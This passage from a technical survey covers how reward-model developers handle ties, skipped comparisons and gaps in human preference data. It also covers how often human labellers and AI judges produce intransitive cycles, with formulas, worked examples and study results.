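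A labeller who sees only two responses per prompt can't produce an individual cycle, so the absence of cycles from much of this data isn't evidence that labellers are consistent. Other experiments are needed to measure how often they contradict themselves.

### Single pairs or rankings?

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, attributes the popularity of single pairs to their simplicity and fit with probabilistic choice models. Rankings like those of InstructGPT's labellers fill more of the profile for the same reading effort, since ranking nine responses gives 36 comparisons. They also can't contain cycles. Xu and colleagues cite an estimate that most people can rank only five to nine alternatives at a time, so ranking doesn't scale far.

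Picking the best of four responses, as in Community Alignment, gives three of the six possible comparisons, because the winner beats each of the others. The three losing responses aren't compared with each other, so this can't create a cycle either.

Comparisons from one ranking are not independent. A ranking of nine responses yields 36 comparisons but carries at most log₂(9!), or about 18.5, bits of information, while 36 independent yes-or-no answers can carry 36 bits. Ouyang and colleagues ran into this problem in training. When they shuffled the comparisons from each ranking into the training data as separate examples, the reward model overfitted in a single pass, so they kept all the comparisons from a prompt together.

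### When does transitivity justify filling a gap?

If a labeller's preferences are transitive, *a* ≻ *b* and *b* ≻ *c* imply *a* ≻ *c*. Adding every comparison that follows in this way gives the transitive closure. For nine responses, eight well-chosen comparisons can be enough to deduce all 36. Hosseini, Khanna and Wang (2026), in *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models*, use the closure to decide which comparisons can be answered. The preference between *a* and *c* is determined if a chain of stated preferences leads from one to the other. If no chain does, the correct answer is that the preference can't be determined. The four language models they tested often got this wrong. Some used an unfounded rule, such as counting how many items each option had beaten, while others missed chains that existed. A developer who uses such models to complete human data could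 therefore add preferences that nobody expressed.

Even if a labeller's preferences are transitive, a comparison deduced from other answers is weaker evidence than a direct answer. Suppose the labeller has a ranking of three poems, with all six rankings equally likely beforehand, and answers one question in ten wrongly. A direct answer comparing *a* and *c* is right 90 per cent of the time. If the labeller says *a* ≻ *b* and *b* ≻ *c*, the deduction that *a* ≻ *c* is right only 84 per cent of the time, because either answer could be wrong.

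The deduction can be wrong for a labeller whose preferences may be cyclic. Labeller 3 in the earlier example said *a* ≻ *b*, *b* ≻ *c* and *c* ≻ *a*. If the developer had asked only the first two questions and deduced the third answer, the record would show *a* ≻ *c*, the opposite of the labeller's own answer, and the cycle would be missing. Applying the closure after the cycle is recorded doesn't help, since it makes each of the three poems both better and worse than each of the others.

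Inferring one tie from others is risky for a different reason. People overlook small differences, so a labeller may see no difference between *a* and *b*, or between *b* and *c*, and still notice that *a* is better than *c*.

### How common are ties, and what do developers do with them?

In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, 148 of the 821 answers, or 18 per cent, were ties. Most of the other figures on ties come from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors send a query to two anonymous models and vote on the responses. *Drawing Conclusions from Draws* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found that 30 to 40 per cent of votes were ties in each of three arena datasets. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) reports a median of 11.4 per cent across pairs of models with many votes. The difference may depend partly on whether an answer like "both are bad" counts as a tie.

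Some developers forbid ties. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) required its 16 annotators to name a winner and relied on a majority vote among at least three of them to handle uncertainty. HelpSteer3-Preference also forces a choice, on a six-step scale that runs from "much better" for one response to "much better" for the other. Wang and colleagues average three answers and round, so a pair on which labellers slightly disagree can get an overall score of 0, which they write as A = B, even though no labeller reported a tie.

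Others collect ties, then either discard them or split them between the two responses. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* trains on 291 of its 821 answers, leaving out ties and slight preferences. According to *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (2024), Chatbot Arena has counted a tie as half a win and half a loss. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) does the same with labellers' votes on MultiPref.

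The choice of tie-breaking rule can greatly change how often two groups of annotators appear to disagree. *Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) compared MultiPref's two expert labellers with its two crowd workers on each pair. The experts disagreed with each other half the time, so their "majority" often depended on the rule. Depending on the rule, experts and crowd workers named opposite winners on 2.5 to 29.8 per cent of pairs. On the 2,885 pairs where each group was unanimous, so that no rule was needed, they named opposite winners 9.2 per cent of the time. On a further 14.4 per cent of these pairs, one group called a tie and the other named a winner.

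### The Rao-Kupper and Davidson models

Two extensions of Bradley-Terry give ties a probability of their own. Write Δ for *r*(*y*) − *r*(*y′*), the difference between two responses' scores. Rao and Kupper (1967) supposed that a judge can't perceive a difference below some threshold and declares a tie instead. In their model,

$$P(y \succ y') = \frac{e^{r(y)}}{e^{r(y)} + \theta e^{r(y')}} = \sigma(\Delta - \log\theta), \qquad \theta \geq 1.$$

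The chance that *y′* wins is σ(−Δ − log θ), and a tie takes up the rest. At θ = 1 there are no ties and the model reduces to Bradley-Terry. Davidson (1970) wanted the odds between winning and losing to stay as they are in Bradley-Terry, and made the chance of a tie proportional to the geometric mean of the two chances of winning:

$$P(y \succ y') = \frac{e^{r(y)}}{e^{r(y)} + e^{r(y')} + 2\nu\, e^{(r(y)+r(y'))/2}}, \qquad \nu \geq 0.$$

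The difference between the Davidson and Rao-Kupper models matters to a developer who discards ties. *Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models* (2026) points out that Davidson's model splits into two steps. The first determines whether there is a winner, and the second determines which option wins, following Bradley-Terry exactly. If labellers behave this way, discarding ties wastes data but leaves the scores correct. If they instead follow the Rao-Kupper model, which doesn't split this way, discarding ties exaggerates the differences between scores.

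Forcing a choice has the opposite effect. Liu, Ge and Zhu (2024), in *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties*, assume that labellers follow the Rao-Kupper model and toss a mental coin when the form won't accept a tie. They prove that a Bradley-Terry model fitted to unlimited data of this kind learns not Δ but

$$\hat{\Delta} = \Delta + \log \frac{2\theta + (1+\theta^2)e^{-\Delta}}{1+\theta^2 + 2\theta e^{-\Delta}}.$$

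The added term always has the opposite sign to Δ, so the learned preference is too weak. The error is at most log((1 + θ²)/2θ) and never reverses the order of two responses. The table shows an example with a true difference of 1, θ = 3 and ν = 1. At these values of θ and ν, two equally good responses tie half the time.

| True difference Δ = 1 | Rao-Kupper, θ = 3 | Davidson, ν = 1 |
|---|---|---|
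| Better response wins | 47.5% | 38.7% |
| Tie | 41.5% | 47.0% |
| Worse response wins | 10.9% | 14.3% |
| Difference learned if ties are dropped | 1.47 | 1.00 |
| Difference learned if labellers must choose | 0.77 | 0.50 |

Counting a tie as half a win for each side produces the same average win rates as the coin toss, so it has the same bias. The assumption that labellers break ties at random is also optimistic. If they favour the longer response, for instance, the reward model will learn to give longer responses higher scores.

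The experimental support is weaker than the theoretical support. Liu, Ge and Zhu corrected for the bias on Anthropic's HH data, and a small model's accuracy at predicting preferences rose from 53 to 60 per cent. But they had no human-labelled ties, so in another experiment they used two language models to label ties among more than 160,000 pairs. One model labelled 847 pairs as ties and the other 3,553, both far smaller shares than people report.

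Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*, built both tie models into Direct Preference Optimization (DPO). For translation, they generated 32 versions of each sentence, scored them with an automatic metric, and treated the two with the closest scores as a tie. Adding these pairs to the training data made translations worse under ordinary DPO but not under the tie-aware variants. No labeller judged the pairs to be ties, so the result is evidence about near-equal pairs but not about human ties.

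Human ties, now available in MultiPref and the arena datasets, give some reason to doubt both models, which make ties more likely as the scores get closer. Tang and colleagues predicted later votes, including draws, slightly better when they ignored draws in updating chatbot ratings, with an average relative improvement of 0.5 to 3 per cent. Removing the same number of votes at random made no difference. Draws were about 36 per cent more likely on queries that GPT-4.1 had rated as very easy or highly objective, and were only weakly related to how close the two chatbots' ratings were. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* does find a link, with a correlation of −0.575 between a chatbot pair's tie rate and the margin between them. Both results can be true, since a correlation across averages doesn't show that closeness has a large effect on any single vote.

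A strong and a weak chatbot can give equally good answers. Both will get the capital of France right, for example, and a voter who calls that a tie is judging the two answers correctly. The finding is a good reason not to pull the chatbots' ratings together after a draw. It is a much weaker reason not to pull the scores of tied answers together in a reward model, which scores the answers themselves.

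### Incomparability and thresholds

Xu and colleagues model the "I can't decide" button by giving each item a score and assuming that people abstain when the difference between two scores, plus noise, falls within a margin λ. With logistic noise, this is the Rao-Kupper model again, with λ = log θ. Abstentions therefore get the same formula as ties, which treats items that are hard to compare as if they had similar scores. This suits two photographs of equally broad smiles, but not the rhyming poem and the witty one, which may be hard to compare because they are so different.

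Their model also gives a partial order, in which *y* is above *y′* whenever its score is higher by more than λ. This is always transitive: if *a* leads *b* by more than λ and *b* leads *c* by more than λ, *a* leads *c* by more than 2λ. But some partial orders can't arise this way. Labeller 2 reported only *b* ≻ *a* and *d* ≻ *c*. Suppose they really found every other pair incomparable. Adding the two leads gives

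$$(s_b - s_c) + (s_d - s_a) = (s_b - s_a) + (s_d - s_c) > 2\lambda,$$

where *s* is an item's score, so at least one bracket on the left exceeds λ. The model has to put *b* above *c* or *d* above *a*, although the labeller did neither. Of the 219 partial orders on four responses, 183 fit such a model.

A developer can also set a threshold on the win rates directly, keeping *y* ≻ *y′* only if P(*y* ≻ *y′*) exceeds some *q* of at least 1/2 and leaving the other pairs uncompared. Cheng and Hüllermeier (2011), in *Label Ranking with Abstention*, point out that the result can contain a cycle if *q* is too low, and that it may not be transitive even without a cycle. For example, if the rates are 0.7 for *a* over *b*, 0.7 for *b* over *c* and 0.55 for *a* over *c*, a threshold of 0.6 keeps the first two preferences and drops the third.

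The threshold *q* needed to prevent cycles depends on the kind of profile. In the Condorcet paradox all three rates are 2/3, so a threshold of 0.6 returns the whole majority cycle and a threshold of 2/3 returns nothing. When all rankings are complete, the three rates around a cycle can't add up to more than 2, so *q* = 2/3 is enough to prevent any cycle of three. Preventing a cycle of *k* responses requires *q* = (*k* − 1)/*k*. In a generalised profile no threshold below 1 is enough, because three labellers can each supply one comparison of a cycle, which makes every rate 1.

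Cheng and Hüllermeier solve this by first fitting a probability distribution over rankings, then applying the threshold to the win rates it predicts. They prove that for two standard families of distribution, Mallows and Plackett-Luce, every *q* from 1/2 up to 1 then gives a proper partial order. This guarantee depends on assuming that there were no real cycles. A Plackett-Luce fit to the Condorcet paradox makes the three responses equal, so the threshold leaves them all uncompared, as if people had no clear preferences between them.

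### A likelihood for partial rankings

The Plackett-Luce model extends Bradley-Terry from pairs to rankings. Give each response a positive strength *v* = e^*r*. The labeller picks a favourite with probability proportional to strength, then picks the next from those that remain, and so on. The probability of the ranking *y*₁ ≻ *y*₂ ≻ … ≻ *y*ₙ is

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \succ \cdots \succ y_n) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} \frac{v_i}{v_i + v_{i+1} + \cdots + v_n}.$$

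When a labeller stops ranking early, the Plackett-Luce likelihood includes only the factors for the choices they made. For example, if four poems have strengths 4, 2, 1 and 1, the probability of picking the first as best is 4/8. Treating that pick as three independent Bradley-Terry comparisons gives 4/6 × 4/5 × 4/5, or about 0.43, which is the wrong likelihood for a single choice.

For other incomplete sets, one can add up the probabilities of all the rankings that agree with the labeller's comparisons. Using three equally strong responses as an example, one can compare this method with a model that treats each comparison as an independent Bradley-Terry draw.

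| The labeller's comparisons | Plackett-Luce | Independent answers |
|---|---|---|
| *a* ≻ *b*, *a* ≻ *c* | 1/3 | 1/4 |
| *a* ≻ *b*, *b* ≻ *c* | 1/6 | 1/4 |
| *a* ≻ *b*, *b* ≻ *c*, *c* ≻ *a* | 0 | 1/8 |

In the second row only one ranking fits, so Plackett-Luce fills in *a* ≻ *c*. In the last row no ranking fits, so a single labeller with a cycle gives the entire dataset a likelihood of zero, whatever the scores. A developer using this model must first remove the cycle or add a model of mistakes. Treating the answers as independent allows cycles, even when the labeller sorted the responses into an order and so couldn't have produced one. The appropriate likelihood therefore depends on the form the labeller filled in.

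### Who skips which pairs?

These models cover how to treat the recorded answers, but not whether those answers are representative. Statisticians call data missing completely at random if the gaps are unrelated to the answers or to anything else that matters, as when a developer assigns pairs by lottery. Data are missing at random, a confusing name, if the gaps depend only on what the developer has recorded. They are missing not at random if the gaps depend on the missing answers even after accounting for what was recorded.

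Suppose 100 labellers compare poems *a* and *b*. Seventy slightly prefer *a*, and 30 strongly prefer *b*. Labellers can skip the question, and 60 per cent of those with a slight preference do so because they find the pair hard. That leaves 28 answers for *a* and 30 for *b*, so the pooled win rate of *a* is 48 per cent instead of 70, and the majority has reversed. Counting each skip as a tie raises the rate only to 49 per cent. If half of each group had skipped instead, there would be 35 answers for *a* and 15 for *b*, and the win rate of *a* would still be 70 per cent despite fewer answers.

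Gaps that depend on recorded facts are easier to correct. Suppose 40 of 50 experts and 20 of 50 crowd workers prefer *a*, so the true rate is 60 per cent. If all the experts answer but only half the crowd workers do, we would expect 50 of the 75 answers to favour *a*, or 67 per cent. Averaging the two groups' rates, 80 and 40 per cent, recovers the true rate. This works only if the dataset records which group each person belongs to.

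Such reweighting cannot correct the skip-button example, because nothing in the record distinguishes the people who skipped from those who answered. The developer would have to ask a random sample of the skippers to choose. The evidence that people skip in this pattern is indirect, because the correlation in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* concerns ties, which people might skip if the form had no tie button.

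Developers create similar gaps when they clean their data. For *MER 2026* (2026), an emotion-recognition competition, three labellers judged each of 1,000 pairs of video descriptions, and the organisers kept the 380 on which there was consensus. Wang and colleagues discard outlying answers, then any pair on which the three closest answers still differ widely. The strong agreement they report among labellers (a weighted kappa of 0.89, where 1 is perfect) therefore applies only to the data they kept. Such filtering may remove careless answers, but it also removes pairs on which people have real and opposing preferences.

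Some preferences are missing because no model wrote the response that would have revealed them. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a grieving user who wants an answer that draws on their faith. When they sampled four responses at a time from one of 21 language models, 60 to 80 per cent of the sets contained no response expressing traditional values, or none expressing "survival" values, which emphasise economic and physical security. Asking a model for four responses "that represent diverse values" raised the average share of sets with a traditional response from 15 to 60 per cent. Statistical correction could not have supplied those comparisons, because neither response in the pair existed.

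### What holds however the gaps are filled?

Another approach is to work out how the missing answers could change the result, without guessing them. A necessary winner wins under every way of completing the profile, and a possible winner wins under at least one. In *Complexity of Terminating Preference Elicitation*, Walsh (2008) studied the computing time needed to tell when an election's result is already certain and the organisers can stop asking questions.

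In the earlier example with three labellers, the recorded answers already guarantee that *a* beats *b* and *b* beats *c* by two votes to one, so neither *b* nor *c* can be the Condorcet winner. Response *a* could win if the open pairs are decided in its favour. Response *d* could also win, even though it lost to both *a* and *b* in the pooled results, because only labeller 1 made those two comparisons. If the other two labellers preferred *d* to everything, it would beat all three rivals. The example therefore has two possible Condorcet winners, *a* and *d*, and no necessary one.

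That calculation allows labellers' missing preferences to be filled in any way, including with cycles. Walsh assumes that the missing preferences are transitive. Labeller 3 already has a cycle, so this profile has no transitive completion, and every response is vacuously a "necessary winner" because there is no completion in which it loses. The definition is useful only if no labeller's existing preferences contain a cycle.

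When missing comparisons are treated as unknown preferences, allowing cycles makes fewer results certain. Suppose three labellers each say *a* ≻ *b* and *b* ≻ *c*, and nobody has compared *a* with *c*. If their preferences are transitive, all three must prefer *a* to *c*, and *a* is certain to be the Condorcet winner. If their preferences may be cyclic, two of them could prefer *c* to *a*, which would create a majority cycle and leave no Condorcet winner. In general, once cycles are possible, an alternative is a necessary Condorcet winner only if the recorded comparisons show a majority preferring it to each other alternative, because missing preferences can no longer be deduced from transitivity.

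Allowing cyclic votes can make the computation easier, though. Checking for a certain Condorcet winner is quick either way, because one can examine each pair separately. Walsh proves that when voters must be transitive, it is much harder to find out whether a candidate can win a knockout tournament with weighted votes, and no fast general method is known even for four candidates. In the proof, *A* plays *B*, the winner plays *C*, and that winner plays *D*. All the undecided voters prefer *A* to *C*. To win, *C* needs some of them to put *B* above *A* and some to put *C* above *B*, but no transitive voter can do both. Finding out whether *C* can win then means finding out whether the voters' weights can be divided into two equal groups, which is a well-known hard problem. A cyclic voter could help *C* in both matches, so one could settle each match separately without dividing the weights.

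These methods suit a small panel whose members have each answered most of the questions. They are almost useless on a dataset like MultiPref, which has 227 labellers. To be certain of winning, a response needs recorded support from at least 114 of them against each rival, but it has support from at most four.

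## How often do individual labellers contradict themselves?

A labeller may answer the same question differently on another day, or may prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. Researchers need to repeat a question to detect the first kind of contradiction, and need one person to compare every pair among at least three responses to detect the second. Feedback datasets seldom contain repeated questions or complete sets of comparisons, so most of the evidence comes from small studies, related fields and AI models that stand in for labellers.

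### Counting cyclic triads

Maurice Kendall and Bernard Babington Smith proposed the standard measure in 1940. Take any three responses, called a triad. The triad is cyclic if the labeller's three answers run in a circle. When a labeller has compared every pair among *n* responses, and response *i* won *s*ᵢ of its comparisons, the number of cyclic triads is

$$d = \binom{n}{3} - \sum_{i=1}^{n} \binom{s_i}{2}.$$

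The first term counts all the triads. In a triad without a cycle, exactly one response beats the other two. Response *i* does this once for every pair of responses it beat, so the sum counts the triads without cycles. Subtracting the sum from the first term leaves the number of cyclic triads.

Suppose a labeller compares five goldfish poems in all ten pairs, and the poems win 3, 2, 2, 2 and 1 times. One poem beats the other two in 3 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 0 = 6 of the ten triads, so the remaining *d* = 4 are cyclic. The largest possible number of cyclic triads is *n*(*n*² − 1)/24 for odd *n* and *n*(*n*² − 4)/24 for even *n*, which is 5 here. The coefficient of consistency, ζ = 1 − *d*/*d*ₘₐₓ, is 0.2, on a scale from 0 (as many cycles as possible) to 1 (none).

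A labeller who tossed a coin for each pair would average 2.5 cyclic triads, because two of the eight ways to answer a triad are cycles. This labeller did worse than that, but it isn't strong evidence of anything, since coin-tossing gives four or more cyclic triads about 30 per cent of the time. The coefficient is hard to compare between studies, because coin-tossing gives an average of 0.75 with three responses, 0.5 with five and 0.3 with nine. The share of triads that are cyclic is easier to interpret, because coin-tossing gives an average of 25 per cent whatever the number of responses.

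When a labeller has compared only some of the pairs, *Can LLMs Rank?* (Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues, 2026) uses the triads for which all three answers exist. The cyclic share among these is an unbiased estimate of the share among all triads, as long as the choice of pairs doesn't depend on the answers. But the share of triads that are complete falls quickly as the labeller compares fewer pairs. If the labeller sees a random 40 per cent of the pairs, only 6.4 per cent of the triads are complete.

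### What error alone predicts

Even a labeller with a perfectly definite ranking will produce some cycles by mistake. Suppose the labeller ranks three poems *a*, *b*, *c* in that order and gets each comparison wrong with probability *p*, independently of the others. A cycle arises if only the answer about *a* and *c* is wrong, or if that answer is right and the other two are wrong. The probability of a cycle is

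$$p(1-p)^2 + p^2(1-p) = p(1-p).$$

If a labeller answers the same question twice, the two answers differ when exactly one of them is wrong, which has probability 2*p*(1 − *p*). On these assumptions, the share of cyclic triads is half the rate of disagreement on a retest. If labellers give the same answer 68 per cent of the time, then 2*p*(1 − *p*) = 0.32, so *p* = 0.2 and 16 per cent of triads should be cyclic. Nine responses form 84 triads, of which about 13 would be cyclic.

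The calculation assumes that the labeller has a strict ranking that stays the same between sessions, that errors are independent, and that every pair is equally easy to get wrong. The last assumption is the least plausible, since people should find it easier to tell the best poem from the worst than from the second best. If errors instead follow a Bradley-Terry model with three evenly spaced responses, the same 32 per cent disagreement corresponds to about 12 per cent cyclic triads. Pokharel and colleagues prove that in such a model, with a fixed gap between neighbours, the cyclic share falls in proportion to 1/*n*² as the number of responses *n* grows, because most triads then contain responses that are far apart. If every pair has the same error rate *p*, the share stays at *p*(1 − *p*). Adding responses is therefore one way to test whether labellers make errors only on pairs that are close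 in quality.

Cycles and retest disagreement can occur independently. Pokharel and colleagues describe a judge who picks a random ranking at the start of each session and answers accordingly. This judge never produces a cycle within a session but agrees with their earlier answers only half the time. Another judge might give the same cyclic answers every time and so pass every retest.

Amidei (2020), in *Aligning Intraobserver Agreement by Transitivity*, proposed measuring transitivity instead of running a retest, because it needs only one session. The paper is theoretical and collects no data. Amidei corrects for chance with kappa, which is the observed rate minus the chance rate, divided by one minus the chance rate. If labellers compare three items in pairs, may report ties and answer at random, 13 of the 27 possible patterns are transitive, or 48 per cent. If they must name a winner, the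 chance rate rises to 75 per cent, and Amidei concludes that the measure doesn't suit forced choices.

That seems too pessimistic. The labeller with 16 per cent cyclic triads has a kappa of (0.84 − 0.75)/0.25 = 0.36. The same labeller's 68 per cent retest agreement, with a chance rate of 50 per cent, also gives a kappa of (0.68 − 0.50)/0.50 = 0.36. Under the equal-error model, both kappas always equal (1 − 2*p*)². The high chance rate makes the estimate less precise but doesn't bias it.

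### Asking the same question again

The 68 per cent in the example comes from *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, in which participants judged responses to their own ChatGPT queries. Ten of them returned after three days and judged 75 pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. The last two columns of the table show the results of applying the equal-error formula to their answers.

| First answer | Preferred the same response again | Implied error rate | Implied cyclic triads |
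|---|---|---|---|
| Slightly better | 17 of 29 (58.6%) | 29% | 21% |
| Much better | 34 of 46 (73.9%) | 15% | 13% |
| All | 51 of 75 (68.0%) | 20% | 16% |

The sample is small. Even if the 75 answers were independent, a 95 per cent confidence interval for agreement would run from about 57 to 78 per cent, which corresponds to between 22 and 11 per cent cyclic triads. The difference between slight and strong preferences is in the expected direction but could be due to chance. Because of it, the researchers trained only on strong preferences. Participants could also answer "about the same", and a tie on the return visit counts as disagreement, so the rate of outright reversals may be lower than 32 per cent. The data can't show whether the predicted cycles occur, because each query had only two responses.

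Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, looked for inconsistency in two existing datasets. In PRISM, people scored chatbot responses, and in PluriHarms, they scored how harmful a prompt was from 0 to 100. Ghafouri and colleagues paired similar items that the same person had scored, and called a pair inconsistent if the scores differed by at least 15 points. They found inconsistency in 136 of 683 pairs in PRISM (20 per cent) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (36 per cent).

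Neither figure is a cycle rate. A person who gives each response one number can't produce a cycle, because numbers always have an order. Some of the differences in PluriHarms were also reasonable. The 673 observations come from seven pairs of prompts, and Ghafouri and colleagues expected people to rate one prompt as more harmful in four of those pairs. On the three pairs they considered equivalent, the two ratings were within 15 points of each other in 71 per cent of 281 observations and more than 30 points apart in 17 per cent. One person gave 100 to a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's boron controls, and 0 to a request for much the same thing in different words.

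Ghafouri and colleagues also report that the median PRISM labeller was inconsistent on 56 per cent of their own similar pairs, and conclude that inconsistency is routine. But a rate based on one or two pairs is very weak evidence of how consistent a labeller is. The rate over all pairs was only 20 per cent, so the labellers who contributed most of the pairs must have been much more consistent than the median.

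More worrying for developers, PluriHarms labellers with above-median inconsistency rated prompts about 13 points less harmful on average than the others did, and removing highly inconsistent labellers reversed the majority's verdict on 18.6 per cent of prompts. The scale may explain some of this, since a person who scores nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Whatever the reason, filtering out inconsistent labellers here also filters out a more permissive view of harm. Demographic, ideological and psychological traits explained almost none of the inconsistency, so a developer couldn't easily screen for it in advance.

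### Choice blindness

In a choice blindness experiment, researchers secretly swap a person's choice and see whether the person notices. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tried this with 50 online participants who compared AI responses. On four of each person's trials, the next page labelled the rejected response as their selection and asked them to explain why they had chosen it. Participants detected 9 per cent of the 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 missed all four. One participant had chosen an answer that explained how Lucifer came to be linked with Venus. After the swap, the participant praised the other answer, which calls Lucifer a planet, as "specific and accurate".

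The 91 per cent figure can't be substituted for *p* as an error rate, because the study wasn't a retest. Nobody asked the participants to choose again, and an ordinary labelling form would have recorded their original choices correctly. They also had to recognise the swap from memory, because the page didn't show the two responses side by side. Some of their explanations fitted the response they had originally chosen, and 40 per cent of them showed some awareness that something had changed.

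Wu concludes that labellers construct their preferences during the task. The experiment is also compatible with people having mild preferences that they soon forget. It gives a good reason to distrust written justifications as evidence of a firm preference. It provides little evidence about how often labellers would reverse themselves, and no direct evidence about cycles.

### Cycles within one person

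No published study appears to count the cycles in individual people's comparisons of language model outputs. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) notes the lack of a curated dataset of intransitive human preferences. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026), an audit of AI models, proposes giving people the same questions to find out whether the models are less consistent than the humans they replace.

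An appendix to *A Multi-Stage Agentic Framework for Effective Counter-Narrative Generation and Refinement* (2026) comes closest to measuring how often individual labellers contradict themselves. Five people compared AI-written texts that rebut a claim, and 83 to 89 per cent of each person's choices fitted the ranking that those choices implied. A ranking is easy to fit to so few comparisons, however. For each claim, a person saw only 170 of the 8,385 possible pairs among 130 texts, so each text appeared in fewer than three of that person's comparisons on average. The paper uses a permutation test to allow for this. Counting cycles would also have been pointless, because with 2 per cent of the pairs chosen at random, one would expect only about three sets of three texts per person for each claim in which all three pairs were compared.

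Other fields have counted cycles person by person. *From Top-Right to User-Right* (2024), a study of where people prefer labels to appear on a map, computes each participant's coefficient of consistency to check whether their judgements are reliable. In the most useful example for feedback data, *Here or There* (2008), Carterette, Bennett and colleagues asked six Microsoft employees with experience of judging web pages which of two pages was more relevant to a search query. There were 51 queries, with about 12 pages each, and the assessors could not call two pages equal. Assessors who preferred page *i* to *j* and *j* to *k* also preferred *i* to *k* more than 99 per cent of the time on average, and no assessor fell below 98 per cent.

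As a share of triads, the cycle rate is even lower than these numbers suggest. A transitive triad contains one chain of the form "*i* over *j*, *j* over *k*", while a cyclic triad contains three. A failure rate of *v* per chain therefore corresponds to a cyclic share of

$$c = \frac{v}{3 - 2v},$$

so 1 per cent of chains is about a third of 1 per cent of triads. A coin-tosser would fail on half of the chains.

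The same assessors agreed with each other on which page was better only about three quarters of the time. People can evidently disagree with each other often without contradicting themselves, so disagreement between labellers is poor evidence of cycles in an individual's rankings.

The assessors' consistency is hard to reconcile with the retest. If a third of 1 per cent of triads are cyclic and errors are independent, assessors should repeat their answers more than 99 per cent of the time. That rate seems too high for people who took a median of about three seconds per judgement. More likely, errors within a session aren't independent. The winning page stayed on screen for the next comparison, so an assessor could carry over an impression of it, right or wrong. Three days later, they might have formed a different impression. Judging web relevance under written guidelines is also a narrower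 task than choosing the better of two chatbot answers. The study shows that low cycle rates are possible, but it would be a poor basis for assuming them in feedback on poems or political advice.

### Cycle rates of AI judges

Developers increasingly use AI models as judges in place of people. A model can label thousands of pairs, so researchers have counted the cycles in its preferences directly. These rates describe AI-generated labels and can't replace the missing data on people, because a model's answers may be inconsistent for reasons that don't apply to people.

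| Judge | Material | Reported rate | Share of all triads |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | long answers | 4.7% | about 1.6% |
| Llama-4-Scout | long answers | 12.2% | about 4.4% |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | long answers | 15.3% | about 5.7% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | summaries (coherence) | 0.8% | 0.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini | summaries (coherence) | 1.4% | 1.4% |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | summaries (coherence) | 2.2% | 2.2% |
| Mistral-Small-3.1 | summaries (coherence) | 4.1% | 4.1% |

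The rates for long answers come from Jahan and colleagues, who tested the AI judges for cycles but not the human labels in their dataset. They set aside triads in which the first two judgements already rule out a cycle, which suggests that their percentages exclude those triads. If so, the coin-tossing rate is 50 per cent. The last column converts the figures on that assumption, using the formula above, and the judges of long answers then look much more like the judges of summaries.

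The rates for summaries come from Gupta and Kumar (2026), in *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability*, who had four models compare eight summaries of each of 30 documents. They stress that although the average rates are low, between 33 and 50 per cent of documents had at least one cycle, depending on the model. Much of this difference arises because eight summaries make 56 triads, so even a low rate per triad can affect many documents. Llama's rate of 0.8 per cent is an average of 0.45 cycles per document. Scattered at random, these cycles would affect about 36 per cent of documents, close to the actual 33 per cent. Mistral's cycles were concentrated in fewer documents. Its average of 2.3 cycles per document would affect about 90 per cent of documents if scattered at random, but half had none. On the worst document, 30 per cent of the triads were cyclic, which is more than coin-tossing would produce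 on average.

In *JEV versus LLMs* (2026), a judge called JEV compared every pair among 80 texts. Of the 82,160 triads, 639 were cyclic, or 0.8 per cent, for a coefficient of 0.97. In a separate test of 27,367 pairs, swapping the order of the two texts reversed 37 per cent of the verdicts to which JEV had given a probability below one half, and none of those above 95 per cent. One would expect this if errors are concentrated on close calls. Pokharel and colleagues, however, studied three small models that ranked homeless households and emergency patients by priority, and found that the cyclic share stayed roughly constant as the number of cases grew. It would have fallen if the cases had evenly spaced Bradley-Terry scores. The model with the fewest cycles was also never the one whose rankings were most stable between runs.

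Because a model can answer the same question many times, researchers can also test whether one noisy ranking explains its cycles. *Models for Paired Comparison Data* (2012), a review, describes the condition to test, strong stochastic transitivity. If a judge picks *a* over *b* 60 per cent of the time and *b* over *c* 70 per cent, it must pick *a* over *c* at least 70 per cent of the time. The Bradley-Terry model always satisfies this condition. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, tested seven models on four tasks and found violations too large for noise to explain in nearly every case, even when the wording and order of the question were fixed. They suggest that each model switches between several consistent rankings, and a mixture of rankings often predicted new answers better. But in eight of the 28 combinations of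 model and task, their fit found only one ranking, so the violations there must have another source.

*Benchmarking the rationality of AI decision making using the transitivity axiom* (2025) seems to show the opposite. It tested ten models on choices between gambles and found strong evidence against transitivity in only 11 instances. But one of its two definitions of transitive behaviour allows a model to switch between transitive rankings, and that definition usually fitted best. A model that switches in this way therefore passes this test but fails the one used by Chawla and colleagues.

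*Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* found that asking models to reason before comparing two responses made them more accurate but also more intransitive, so fewer cycles don't necessarily mean better judgements. Most of the models in these studies are well behind current ones, so the specific rates will soon be out of date.

### Four causes and how to tell them apart

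The simplest cause of a contradiction is error. The labeller has a ranking but misreads a response, gets tired or clicks the wrong button. If so, asking about each pair many times and taking the most frequent answer should recover the ranking, and developers can use training methods that allow for a given rate of mistakes. Ghafouri and colleagues doubt that inattention explains most of the inconsistencies they found, because these persisted among people who passed attention checks.

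A labeller may also switch criteria from one pair to the next. For example, they might give each of three poems a score out of five for rhyme, wit and feeling, then judge each pair by the quality on which the two poems' scores differ most.

| Poem | Rhyme | Wit | Feeling |
|---|---|---|---|
| *a* | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| *b* | 1 | 5 | 3 |
| *c* | 3 | 1 | 5 |

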